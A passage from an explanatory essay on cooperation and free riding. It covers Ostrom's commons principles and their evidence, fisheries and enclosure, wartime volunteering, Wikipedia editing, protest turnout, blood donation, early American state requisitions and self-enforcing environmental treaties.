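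| 4. Monitors who are users or answer to them | Monitors catch cheats, and everyone else can see whether others comply. |
| 5. Penalties that start small and rise | A first offender learns that others have noticed but has little cause for resentment. Repeat offenders lose more. |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Members cannot escape a duty by reinterpreting it, for instance by sending a child to do an adult's day of work. |
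| 7. Government acceptance of the users' right to make rules | A rule-breaker cannot ask officials to overturn the rules. |
| 8. Several layers of organisation in larger systems | Local groups deal with local cheating, and a higher body stops one group from free riding on another. |

Ostrom thought most users followed the rules as long as others did. A farmer who checks on his neighbours and finds nobody cheating learns that he can safely keep complying. This private benefit helps explain why users don't leave all the monitoring to others.

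Small penalties suit such people because even a reliable member may break a rule in an emergency. In some Japanese villages, mounted "detectives" patrolled the common land when it was closed and demanded cash and sake from anyone they caught. One detective found thirty intruders, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles for their vegetables. They thought the village headman had set the opening day too late. The intruders had to donate to the village school. Persistent offenders could face much heavier fines, ostracism and even banishment.

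### Do the principles predict success?

None of the failed systems in Ostrom's book had more than three of the eight principles, while the robust ones had nearly all that applied to them. But she had derived the principles from some of those robust systems, so this comparison was not an independent test.

For her 2009 chapter, she drew on a review of 33 papers by other scholars, which her student Michael Cox had coded. Twenty-four, or 73 per cent, gave the principles strong or moderate support, and only one strongly opposed them. A larger review, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), examined 91 studies and coded 77 cases. The table shows how often groups managed their resources successfully with and without certain features. The totals differ because many case studies did not mention every feature.

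| Feature | Successes with it | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Benefits are in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Penalties start small and rise | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Government accepts the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Organisation has several layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

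These differences are large, but they don't prove that the principles caused the successes. A researcher who finds a flourishing forest may look harder for rules that explain it. Causation can also run the other way. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 community forests in India, where those with guards were in worse condition than those without, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble.

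Critics also argued that the principles leave out too much. Markets can draw people away from a resource or lead them to sell more of it, and a powerful family may control a village assembly even if everyone is allowed to attend. Herders in dry parts of Africa often need flexible boundaries because rain may fall on their neighbours' land one year and on their own the next. Cox and colleagues accepted that the list was incomplete, but noted that papers with little new evidence were far more critical of the principles than studies of actual cases.

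Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, later recoded 69 of the same cases to find out which principles have to occur together. They split the eight principles into 11 components and counted a case as successful only if the resource had not deteriorated and the users had no serious problems of conflict or trust. Successful cases had an average of 8.7 components, compared with 4.3 for unsuccessful ones. No single component was very informative on its own. Rules that suited local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions mattered for fisheries, forests and irrigation alike. Clear limits on membership mattered more for resources that move around, such as tuna, and monitoring mattered more for those that stay in one place, such as trees. These finer conclusions are less secure because only 27 cases had information on every component.

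### Forest patrols in Ethiopia

Case studies rarely measure how cooperative the users are. A 2010 study by Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld did so for 49 groups in Ethiopia's Bale Mountains, each with the right to use and manage a piece of forest. Members played a public goods game in pairs for real money, which showed who was a conditional cooperator. The share of conditional cooperators ranged from none of the members tested in some groups to a large majority in others.

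Groups with more conditional cooperators had more young trees per hectare, a sign that their members were not cutting or grazing too heavily. Conditional cooperators also spent more time patrolling the forest than free riders did, and the researchers concluded that these patrols were an important reason why groups with more of them had more young trees. This is some of the best evidence that behaviour in the experimental games is related to how people treat a resource they depend on. But it is a correlation, and people whose forest was already doing well may have found it easier to trust one another. The groups were also small, and their rights to the forest were secure.

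### When anyone could join in

The destruction of the North American bison closely resembles Hardin's story of a pasture open to all. The economist M. Scott Taylor, in *Buffalo Hunt* (2011), traced the final slaughter to European tanners, who learned in the early 1870s to turn bison hides into industrial leather. Hunters then killed the 10 to 15 million bison left on the Great Plains in little more than ten years. A hunter who spared an animal would only have left it for another hunter. Taylor argued that the European market was large enough to absorb the hides without a collapse in price that might have slowed the killing.

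Free riding contributed to the slaughter of the bison, but so did the United States government's choice not to limit the hunting. In 1874 Congress passed a bill to protect the bison, but President Grant did not sign it. Some officials and army officers welcomed the slaughter because it deprived the Native peoples of the Plains of their main source of food.

Fisheries far from shore have also been hard to close to newcomers. Ostrom's opening chapter, *Reflections on the Commons* (1990), begins with Georges Bank off New England, where catches of cod, flounder and haddock had fallen to a quarter of their 1960s level. Farther north, foreign fleets had badly depleted several stocks before Canada extended its authority to 200 miles from the coast in the 1970s.

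Government control did not save the northern cod off Newfoundland. Canadian scientists overestimated how many fish remained, the government allowed catches that were too high, and in 1992 it had to close the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. Early attempts at regulation had even encouraged people to register as fishers, because many feared that licences would later be scarce. The number of registered fishers in Newfoundland rose from about 15,000 in 1974 to 35,000 in 1980.

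### Failures among people who knew one another

Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, had good rules for taking turns but no effective limit on how many people could join in. Its fishers hauled in half-mile nets from a beach with room for only two at a time, and they rotated the nets so that each had a chance at the best place and time of day. The anthropologist Paul Alexander, who lived there for two years, recorded three murders in the village but never saw a dispute about the order of the nets.

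The trouble came from inheritance. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets, a man with one share received 1/160 of the catch. If his two sons divided that share, each would get 1/320. But if one of them joined in building another net, there would be 168 shares and each son could have a full one. Both would get almost twice as much, even if the new net brought in no more fish. In that case their gain would come from the other owners, who would each get about 5 per cent less.

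One family after another made the same calculation, and by 1971 the village had 100 nets, although 20 or 30 would have been enough. A net cost about three times what an average household earned in a year, and was used only seven times in 1971. Legislation in 1933 had limited the village to the 32 nets it had then, but some fishers persuaded officials not to enforce it.

The fishers in Turkey's Bay of Izmir did not even set up a rotation. About 1,800 people fished there in 1983, with several kinds of boat and equipment. Any limit would have favoured some of them over others, and no organisation represented them all. In California's Mojave region, landowners pumped groundwater faster than rain replaced it. A public agency went to court to try to settle everyone's rights at once, but large and small users could not agree on whether they shared one basin or several, and the agency suspended the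 case in 1974. In other Californian basins that Ostrom had studied, around Los Angeles, users negotiated limits with the help of courts and new public bodies.

Some groups have workable rules but cannot rely on the government to respect them. The 99 fishers of Port Lameron in Nova Scotia divided their waters into zones for different kinds of equipment. If an outsider laid lines across theirs, they complained over the radio, with an implied threat to cut his gear. But Canadian officials treated the whole coast as open to anyone with a licence, so Ostrom classed the arrangement as fragile. In Nepal the government nationalised the forests to protect them. Villagers who had looked after their local forests felt they had lost control of them and started taking as much as they could. The government reversed its policy in 1978 and began returning forests to the villages, with encouraging results.

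### How typical are the survivors?

Ostrom chose her long-lived cases because they had survived, so they show what lasting systems look like but are a poor guide to how common such systems are. Suppose that 1,000 villages once set up rules for their pastures, and that each year 1 in 200 of the surviving arrangements broke down. After 500 years about 80 would remain. A researcher could write a convincing book about those survivors even though more than nine in ten of the original arrangements had failed.

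Ostrom wrote that her cases showed the "feasibility (but obviously not the likelihood)" of lasting self-government. They refute the claim that users always ruin what they share, since a few clear exceptions are enough to do that. But a village setting up a new fishery can't use them to estimate its chances of success.

Japanese villages once held about 12 million hectares of forest and mountain meadow in common. The political scientist Margaret McKean reported that she had not yet found one of these commons that suffered ecological destruction while it was still a commons. Many villages later sold or divided their land, which ended the commons without necessarily ruining the land.

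The size of the groups also limits what the cases show. The largest group in Ostrom's book had about 15,000 users, all in one country and heavily dependent on the resource. The populations in her cases were mostly stable, and people expected their grandchildren to farm the same land. Users of an ocean fishery seldom have any of these advantages.

### Can layers replace smallness?

Ostrom's eighth principle, for larger systems, was organisation in layers. The irrigated plain of Murcia in Spain had about 13,300 farms, divided among some 30 irrigation communities averaging about 440 farms each. Each community employs guards to patrol its own canals. The heads of the communities meet once a year to approve a common budget and elect an executive. The higher level thus has only about 30 members, few enough to notice if one stops cooperating.

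In the Philippines, nine irrigation societies formed a federation that rebuilt their shared dam each year after floods damaged it. Three societies supplied 48 per cent of the labour and materials and received 55 per cent of the water. The three that supplied least contributed 22 per cent and received 20 per cent. A different division of the water would have produced more crops, but the societies would have had to renegotiate how much work each did. When a researcher asked members about their main problems, none complained about how the federation shared the water.

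These examples show that layered organisation can extend cooperation from hundreds of users to thousands, but the wider evidence is weaker. Of all the components Cox and colleagues tested, layered organisation had the weakest link with success, and the only link that was not statistically significant by the usual standard. They also did not analyse large systems that went beyond local communities, so we don't know from their work whether the principles apply there.

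Recent work has concentrated on what governments can do to help. DeCaro, Schlager and Frimpong Boamah (2025), in *The State-reinforced self-governance framework*, argue that governments should give users legal authority, clear responsibilities and enough money to act, not just leave them alone. They cite earlier research on six American river basins, where a lack of these things was associated with a failure to adapt. Their article offers a way to diagnose such problems but does not test the remedy. *The Architecture of the Common Good* (2026), a systematic review of research in public administration, concluded that the field still had no coherent theory of the state's active role.

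### Were England's common fields inefficient?

A shared resource can also survive for centuries while producing less than it could. In much of England, families farmed their own strips of land, scattered across large open fields, and everyone's animals grazed the stubble after the harvest. Village by-laws set the grazing dates and often limited the number of animals. Enclosure ended these grazing rights and replaced the scattered strips with separate, compact farms. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts, which covered about a fifth of England.

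The economic historian Robert Allen argued in a 1982 article that enclosure mainly redistributed farm income and did little to increase it. Rents rose sharply on enclosed land, which many contemporaries took as proof of better farming. Allen found that enclosed farms were not much more efficient than open-field ones and concluded that landlords largely gained at their tenants' expense. In *Enclosure and the Yeoman* (1992), he added that open-field farmers had adopted many of the improvements usually credited to enclosure.

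Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer reached a different conclusion in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (2022). They studied all the parliamentary enclosures between 1750 and 1830 and found that enclosure led to significantly higher crop yields. Landowners may have enclosed the most promising parishes first, which would make enclosure look better than it was. To account for this, the researchers used a feature of the parliamentary process that made enclosure more likely in some parishes for reasons unrelated to their farming.

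The newer study's method is better suited to isolating the effect of enclosure than Allen's comparison of existing farms. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, since Allen asked whether farms got more from the same land, labour and equipment, and a field can yield more grain per acre simply because the farmer has spent more on it. On balance, the newer study makes it likely that the open fields held back output, but neither account describes land that its users had ruined.

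The two studies largely agree about who gained. Heldring and colleagues found that enclosure made landownership more unequal. Parliament usually required the consent of those who owned most of the land by value, so a few large owners could outvote many small ones. Cottagers who had kept a cow on the common by custom rather than legal right often received nothing. If enclosure did raise output, the winners could in principle have compensated the cottagers.

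### Hardin's correction

Hardin eventually accepted part of the criticism. He titled a 1994 article *The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons*. In *Science* in 1998, he wrote that, to judge from his critics, his "weightiest mistake" had been leaving out the word "unmanaged". He accepted that a managed commons might succeed or fail, depending on the details, but still maintained that an unmanaged one was certain to end in ruin once people overused it.

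The added word changes the argument. If a commons can be managed, the example of the herdsmen shows only that people who share a pasture need rules to keep them from destroying it. Hardin described management as a choice between socialism and private enterprise. Törbel fits neither well, because each family owned its cows, but the citizens held the pasture in common and managed it themselves.

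## When have very large numbers contributed without being forced?

Very large numbers of people have contributed voluntarily when a task needed only a small share of those who benefited from it. They have also done so for a limited time when a war made the need obvious. In each of the four cases below, most people left the work to others, but there were still enough volunteers to write an encyclopedia and keep hospitals supplied with blood. There were not enough to keep the British army up to strength in a long war.

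| Case | Contributors | People who did not contribute | Cost to each contributor | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British army, August 1914 to December 1915 | 2.47 million | About three in four men aged 15 to 49 | Years of service and a high risk of death | 17 months |
| Wikipedia | About 250,000 active editors | More than 99.9 per cent of readers | From a few minutes to many hours a week | Since 2001 |
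| Hong Kong's march of 1 July 2003 | About 500,000 | More than nine in ten residents | An afternoon in the heat and some risk of arrest | One day, in a series of yearly marches |
| Blood donation in England | Just under 800,000 a year | About 98 per cent of the population | About an hour and 470 ml of blood each time | Since the 1940s |

### Volunteering for war

Britain entered the First World War without conscription. By the end of 1915, volunteers made up 24.6 per cent of men aged 15 to 49 in England and Wales and 26.9 per cent in Scotland, according to figures cited in *Voluntary recruitment in Scotland, 1914-1916* (Young, 2001). Not all the others were free riding, since some were too young, unfit or doing essential work. No single recruit could expect to change the outcome of the war, yet the volunteers took a far greater risk than anyone in a laboratory game. About one in eight of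 the men who served in the British forces died.

Almost 300,000 men joined the British army in August 1914 and 463,000 in September. The biggest rush followed news that British troops were retreating from Mons in Belgium, which means many men volunteered when the war was going badly. In October the number fell to 137,000, partly because the army could not house or equip so many recruits and had raised its minimum height to turn some away. It soon relaxed the rule, but recruitment never returned to its early level. In September 1915 fewer than 72,000 men joined.

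The army also let men from the same town, workplace or football club serve together in local "Pals" battalions. A clerk could not tell what millions of strangers would do, but he could see whether his colleagues were joining. If they were, he could go with people he liked, and if he stayed behind, he would have to explain himself to them. But the battalions concentrated the losses. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, about 700 men of the Accrington Pals attacked, and 584 were killed, wounded or missing.

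### How voluntary was it?

Some recruits had strong material reasons to join. Many people lost their jobs when war broke out, and the army paid a private a shilling a day and gave his wife a separation allowance. From October 1914 the allowance was 12 shillings and sixpence a week, part of which was deducted from his pay. Young argues that unemployment was the main reason working-class Scots enlisted, and that recruiting slowed as industry recovered.

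This explanation works less well for Britain as a whole. Men in finance, commerce and the professions were generally less likely to be poor than men in industry, but about 40 per cent of them had enlisted by early 1916, compared with fewer than 30 per cent of men in industry. The historian Jay Winter thought popular feeling mattered more than money in the first phase of the war.

Men also faced social pressure to enlist. In August 1914 a retired admiral organised women in Folkestone to hand white feathers, a symbol of cowardice, to men in civilian clothes, and women elsewhere took up the practice. Historians know about it largely from memories recorded decades later, so they cannot say how many men enlisted because of it.

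Most men resisted the social and economic pressures to enlist, so Young goes too far in calling those pressures "irresistible" compulsion and concluding that the new armies were voluntary in name only. A white feather was a painful penalty for refusing, but much milder than prison. Unemployment limited a man's choices, but it was a punishment for staying at home only where employers dismissed men to make them enlist.

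The volunteers were much less free once they had joined. Most had signed up for three years or the duration of the war, and the army shot more than 250 men for desertion. British volunteering is therefore good evidence that millions will agree to a dangerous common task, but not that they would have kept at it if free to go home.

### Why volunteers were not enough

The army constantly needed new men to replace the dead and wounded. By the autumn of 1915 its leaders wanted at least 30,000 recruits a week, almost twice the number volunteering each week that September. The most willing men had largely enlisted already, and those who remained knew far more about the danger.

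The government made a last attempt at persuasion with the Derby Scheme. Canvassers visited men aged 18 to 41 and asked them to enlist or to promise to serve when called. The prime minister assured married men that the army would not call them until the single men had gone. This assurance was aimed at conditional cooperators, but 38 per cent of the single men outside essential jobs did not come forward. The government then had to break its promise to the married men or compel the single ones. It conscripted single men in January 1916 and married men that May.

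Volunteering had also taken many men who were more useful at home. A skilled miner might enlist while a man whose work mattered less to the war stayed behind. Conscription let the government keep workers in their jobs as well as send others to fight. While service was voluntary, Scotland, with its shipyards and heavy industry, had supplied a larger share of its men than England and Wales. Conscription then took 14.6 per cent of Scotland's men, compared with 22.1 per cent in England and Wales.

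Ireland gives some indication of what might have happened in Britain without conscription, because the government never enforced it there. The University of Limerick counts 89,000 Irish volunteers in 1914 and 1915 combined, 19,000 in 1916 and 14,000 in 1917. Volunteering would probably have fallen less in Britain, since the Easter Rising of 1916 and its suppression turned many Irish people against the army.

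### Who writes Wikipedia?

Wikipedia requires much less of its contributors and needs a far smaller share of its users to contribute. When it turned 25 in January 2026, it had more than 65 million articles in over 300 languages and about 250,000 active volunteer editors. Readers visit it on roughly 1.5 billion devices a month, or about 6,000 for every editor. Sorin Matei and Brian Britt found that even among editors, 1 per cent produced about 77 per cent of the text during the site's first ten years.

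Nobody has to edit, and an editor who stops loses nothing except perhaps some standing among other editors. Some people edit because they enjoy the subject or cannot leave a mistake alone, and others may get a warm glow from giving. The site still depends on enforcement, most of it voluntary. Editors undo vandalism, and volunteer administrators can block the people responsible. Donations pay for servers and staff, but only about 2 per cent of readers give money, so most free ride on the donations too.

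When Chinese-language Wikipedia lost many of its readers and editors, the remaining contributors did less, although Olson's theory suggests that people should contribute more when there are fewer others to rely on. The loss came in October 2005, when the Chinese government blocked the site in mainland China. People in places such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore could still use it, and had more gaps to fill than before. Zhang and Zhu (2011) used the block as a natural experiment in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, and found that contributors who were not blocked cut their contributions by an average of 42.8 per cent.

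Zhang and Zhu concluded that contributors enjoy social benefits that grow with the size of the group, partly because contributions fell most among those who seemed to value such benefits most. But concern for readers could have had a similar effect. Suppose an editor spends an hour on an article that saves each reader one minute. The article saves ten hours in total if it has 600 readers, but only one hour if it has 60. An altruist would therefore have less reason to write for the smaller audience. The block also took away collaborators, which may have made editing less rewarding for anyone.

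Either way, the result contradicts a theory in which contributors care only about their own use of the encyclopedia. It also makes a recent fall in readership more worrying. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, reported that human page views had fallen by about 8 per cent in a year. It attributed this partly to search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's text, and warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors. People who get Wikipedia's facts from a chatbot still benefit from the editors' work, but the editors cannot see them, and they never come across the edit button.

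Wikipedia has lost active editors before and survived. The number on the English edition fell from about 51,000 in 2007 to 31,000 in 2013, then partly recovered. Wikipedia's text remains free, but some of its heaviest users, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, pay the Wikimedia Foundation for a faster and more reliable feed of it.

### Protest in Hong Kong

For years, people in Hong Kong marched for democratic rights every 1 July. The 2003 march drew about half a million people and led the government to withdraw a national security bill. Opponents of the bill who stayed at home benefited as much as those who marched.

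Expecting a large turnout may make a person more or less likely to march. Economists call contributions strategic complements if each person has more reason to contribute when more of the others do, and strategic substitutes if each has less. In the assurance game, contributions are complements because one person's gift is useful only if the rest give. In the 100-member fund, they are neither, because giving costs a net 96 cents whatever the others do.

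Expecting a larger turnout could make someone more or less likely to join a protest. Suppose a government will give in if 100,000 people march. Someone who expects 20,000 may think the march is hopeless, and raising their estimate to 90,000 could persuade them to join. Someone who expects 300,000 may think the march will succeed without them, and raising their estimate to 400,000 would not persuade them to join.

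Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested how people react to learning how many others plan to protest. A week before the 2016 march, they asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and to guess what share of the other participants did. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, 17 per cent. Two weeks after the march, they asked all 1,234 students whether they had gone.

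| Student's earlier guess | Marched, if not told the figure | Marched, if told the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17 per cent | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17 per cent | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students who learned that more people planned to march than they had thought became less likely to go, and those who learned that fewer planned to march became more likely. Their contributions were therefore strategic substitutes. But only 37 of the students marched. The fall in the first group is statistically weak, and the rise in the second depends on a comparison group in which only one person marched. Both results fit this pattern and come from separate groups, which makes chance a less likely explanation for both.

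Cantoni and colleagues also considered explanations other than free riding. Students thought that a larger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown, so some may have stayed away out of fear. Marching in a small crowd may also show friends more commitment. The researchers thought that expecting a large turnout was most likely to keep people home in a long-running movement under a government that allowed some dissent. It might instead draw people in during a single uprising that would either topple a dictator or be crushed.

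### Strangers, friends and enjoyable crowds

Later studies have found both reactions. *Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) asked 1,510 adults in Germany's four largest cities to estimate how many of the others would join a climate strike on 20 September 2019. On average they guessed 25 per cent, but only 11 per cent went to their local rally. Using information given to a random part of the sample, the study estimated that expecting turnout to be one percentage point higher made a person 0.67 percentage points less likely to go. The University of Hamburg (2023) concluded that organisers should avoid exaggerating how many people they expect.

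Even committed activists may leave work to one another. In *Political Activists as Free Riders*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2023) told canvassers for a large European party how many of their colleagues intended to canvass. Those who learned that they had underestimated the number planned to do less canvassing, and did less.

In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, the same team (Hager, Hensel and colleagues) gave 1,464 potential protesters in Germany either a high or a low forecast of turnout. The high forecast made right-wing supporters less willing to protest and left-wing supporters more willing. The left-wing protests were more like street parties, and their supporters had closer ties to the movement and could expect more public approval. A bigger crowd therefore offered left-wing supporters benefits they could enjoy only by attending.

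People seem to respond differently to friends' participation than to strangers'. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) gave some Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend one protest. This made them more likely to attend later protests, but only if enough people in their social network had received the incentive too. Someone who would stay home from a march of 100,000 strangers may still go if their friends are going, much as men joined the Pals battalions with their friends.

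Movements that rely on such bursts of effort rarely sustain them. *Protests*, by Cantoni, Kao and colleagues, covers 1.2 million protest events between 1980 and 2020 and finds that movements typically rise to a peak and then decline. Hong Kong's marches continued for an unusually long time, but attendance ranged from 17,000 to more than 460,000 by one independent count, and the authorities banned the march in 2020.

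A large turnout also doesn't guarantee the result protesters want. Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, told politically interested Germans about turnout at major climate demonstrations during a national election. Learning about the turnout made them think the movement was more effective, but did not change their views on the environment or their voting intentions.

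### Does payment drive out blood donors?

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared blood donation in Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the system in the United States, where many people sold their blood. He argued that the American system produced more waste and more infected blood, because people who needed the money had a reason to hide an illness. He also claimed that a market in blood "represses the expression of altruism", so that paying some people would lead others to stop giving.

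The economist Kenneth Arrow found this last claim puzzling, because a person who wants to give blood for nothing can still do so when someone else sells it. One answer is that payment changes what a gift means. Donors who were once proud of helping a stranger may feel that they have only saved a hospital a few pounds, or fear that others will think they did it for the money.

An experiment in Gothenburg gave Titmuss partial support. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 262 students whether they would take the health examination needed to become blood donors. Among the women, 52 per cent agreed when offered nothing, 30 per cent when offered 50 kronor (then about 7 dollars), and 53 per cent when they could give the money to charity. Payment had no clear effect on the men. The sample was small, and the experiment measured willingness to take the examination rather than actual blood donation.

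Larger studies of actual donations mostly contradict him. Lorenz Goette and Alois Stutzer offered rewards to some of more than 10,000 previous donors in Zurich. A lottery ticket raised the share who gave from 42 per cent to about 47 per cent, while a free cholesterol test made no clear difference. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim studied almost 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and found that rewards such as T-shirts and gift cards raised donations by 15 to 20 per cent. Some of the extra donors would otherwise have gone to a drive nearby, so total supply rose by less.

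Titmuss was therefore wrong if he meant that any reward reduces the supply of blood. But gift cards differ from wages, and fines and payments have reduced goodwill in some other settings. Modern tests have also weakened his point about infected blood, since laboratories in 1970 could not yet detect many of the viruses involved.

He was right that a rich country can meet its hospitals' need for blood without paying donors. The World Health Organization counts 79 countries that collect more than 90 per cent of their blood from unpaid volunteers. In another 54, more than half comes from paid donors or from patients' relatives and friends, who give to replace what the patient uses. But drug companies also need huge quantities of plasma, the liquid part of blood, to make medicines. About two-thirds of the world's plasma comes from the United States, where companies may pay donors. Several countries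 that refuse to pay their own donors import medicines made from American plasma, so they still depend partly on paid donors.

The supply of unpaid donors can also be precarious. In June 2025 the English blood service said that it had just under 800,000 donors and needed more than a million, and warned that it might have to declare a critical shortage. Too many donors at once can lead to waste, because red cells keep for only about six weeks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans gave so much that blood banks had to throw away more than 200,000 units. A service that books appointments and calls donors when it needs their blood type can make better use of the same number of willing donors.

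### When a minority is enough

Some projects need only a small share of the population to volunteer. England could meet its need for blood if about 1 person in 50 gave. If hospitals needed blood from 1 person in 5, the present level of giving would fall far short. The British army needed a much larger share of a narrower group, and needed replacements every week.

It also helps if contributions last. A good Wikipedia article stays useful after its author loses interest, so a few thousand hours of work can serve readers for years. Blood donors and soldiers have to be replaced, and protesters may have to return to the streets whenever a government revives an unpopular plan.

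The most important condition is that those who don't contribute do no damage. Someone who reads Wikipedia without editing it leaves the articles as good as before, and a healthy person who never gives blood takes none from the hospital. In a fishery, however, those who keep fishing deplete the stock. Suppose 100 boats each catch 20 tonnes a year from a stock that can sustain a total catch of 1,000. If two crews stop fishing, the catch falls from 2,000 tonnes to 1,960, and the fishery still collapses. A blood bank can run on donations from two per cent of the population, but at least half of the fishing has to stop to save this fishery, and the remaining crews can undo the others' sacrifice by catching the fish they left.

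## Can governments cooperate when nothing above them can compel?

Governments can cooperate without a higher authority, but usually only when an agreement requires little of them, when staying out would leave them worse off than joining, or when the most important governments would gain from acting anyway. No police force can make a national government keep its promises, so relations between governments come close to a test of cooperation without central coercion. In an early case, the American states in the 1780s paid less than half of what Congress asked them for. The treaty that saved the ozone layer was much more successful.

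### Congress asks the states for money

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, took effect in 1781 and gave Congress no power to tax. Congress could only divide national expenses among the thirteen states and send each a request, called a requisition, for its share. Dougherty (2000), in *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods*, applied Olson's theory to this system. An army that kept the British out protected every state, including those that hadn't paid, so the theory predicts that at most one state would typically contribute.

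The states did better than that. By Dougherty's count in the same book, they paid about 40 per cent of the money and supplied about half of the soldiers that Congress requested. But payments dwindled after the war. In 1785 Congress requested 3 million dollars, and New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the request, according to a textbook from Macmillan. In 1786 Congress asked for 3.8 million dollars and, according to the legal scholar Calvin Johnson, collected 663 dollars.

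Dougherty's main explanation for why the states paid anything, in the chapter *State Contributions and Private Interests*, is that they paid when they got something for themselves. He quotes Joseph Jones, a contemporary, complaining that states "exposed to danger strain every nerve" while safer ones were negligent. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) used data on troop requisitions to compare this explanation with a sense of duty to the Union. With one caveat, the results fitted self-interest better. Congress also let states pay part of their quotas in certificates for interest on the national debt, so some of the benefit went to their own citizens.

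The economist Russell Sobel (1999) disputes that the requisition system failed, pointing out that Congress collected a larger share of what it requested than the states, or later the new federal government, collected of their own taxes. This is a fair reason not to judge requisitions by a standard that no tax of the time met, but a collection rate doesn't show whether the government had enough money. In *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion*, Cain and Dougherty (1999) argue that the states had the resources to fund a national army against the 1786–87 uprising of indebted Massachusetts farmers, but held them back. Massachusetts put the rebellion down with a militia that wealthy merchants paid for.

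Congress had tried to get a reliable income of its own. It asked for a duty on imports in February 1781, but the request finally failed in December 1782, according to CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), a University of Wisconsin document collection. It tried again in 1783. Any change to the Articles needed the consent of all thirteen states, so one refusal could block it. In 1786, according to the Tax Foundation, Congress considered late fees of 10 per cent a year for states that didn't pay, and a power to collect the taxes itself, but neither became law.

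The Constitution of 1787 let Congress tax people directly instead of asking their states for money. Its drafters had other aims, such as regulating trade, but the lack of revenue was among their main complaints. They also dropped the unanimity rule, so ratification by nine states was enough to put the Constitution into effect among the states that ratified it. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when it ratified by a margin of two votes shortly after the United States Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

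### When is a treaty stable?

Governments today show no sign of giving a world congress the power to tax, so their treaties have to survive without such a body. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied what such treaties can achieve. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

McEvoy, in *Not It*, sets out a simple version of the theory. Suppose each of ten countries can make one cut in pollution, which costs it 2.5 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. No country will cut alone. Members of a treaty will cut if they gain from it as a group, which requires at least three members.

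- With three members, each pays 2.5 and receives 3, so it gains 0.5. If one leaves, the other two stop cutting, because they would each pay 2.5 for a benefit of 2. The country that left loses its 0.5.
- Each of the seven outsiders gains 3 for nothing. An outsider that joined would gain only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so it stays out.
- With four members, each gains 1.5. But any of them could leave and gain 3, because the remaining three would carry on.

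Three is therefore the only stable number, although each country would gain 7.5 if all ten cut. The result depends on how much a cut costs.

| Cost of a cut | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain from that treaty | Total gain if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 27.0 | 45 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5 |

All ten countries join only when a cut costs a country nearly as much as it is worth to all ten together, and then the treaty achieves little. Barrett's own model also lets countries choose how much to cut, but he reaches a similar conclusion, that treaties "can do little to improve on the noncooperative outcome" when many countries share a resource.

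Large treaties also achieved little when Barrett considered repeated interaction, in which countries can threaten to stop cutting if anyone cheats. Carrying out the threat hurts the countries that made it, so after someone cheats they would all prefer to forgive and start again, and a potential cheat can foresee this. Barrett therefore counted only punishments that the other countries would still want to carry out when the time came.

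McEvoy tested the simple theory on students in groups of ten, who could see one another's decisions as they made them. When a coalition needed three members, one formed in 96 per cent of trials, with 4.3 members on average, more than the theory predicts. When it needed six, one formed in only 62 per cent of trials and rarely had a seventh member. These students did far better than the participants in Dixit and Olson's model, who had to decide without knowing who else would join. But many were quick to opt out when joining was expensive, and some may have let a coalition fail so that others could not free ride on it.

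### What a trade penalty adds

In the ten-country example, suppose a cut costs 2.5 and members restrict trade with outsiders, with each member's restrictions costing an outsider 0.2. A country that stays out saves 1.5, the cost of a cut minus its own benefit from it. If three other countries have joined, it loses only 0.6 in trade, so it still stays out. If eight others have joined, it loses 1.6, so it is better off joining too.

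A treaty of three and a treaty of all ten are now both stable. The problem has become an assurance game, in which each country needs to be confident that enough others will join. It can help if the treaty takes effect only once a certain number of countries have ratified it. The example ignores what members lose by restricting their own trade. If that loss were large, outsiders might not believe the threat.

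Payments can also widen membership. In the original treaty of three, a fourth country would lose 1.5 by joining, but its cut would benefit the other nine countries by 9 in total. They could easily afford to compensate it, unless each left the others to pay.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, was thinning badly over Antarctica each spring. The main cause was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and they soon agreed to eliminate them.

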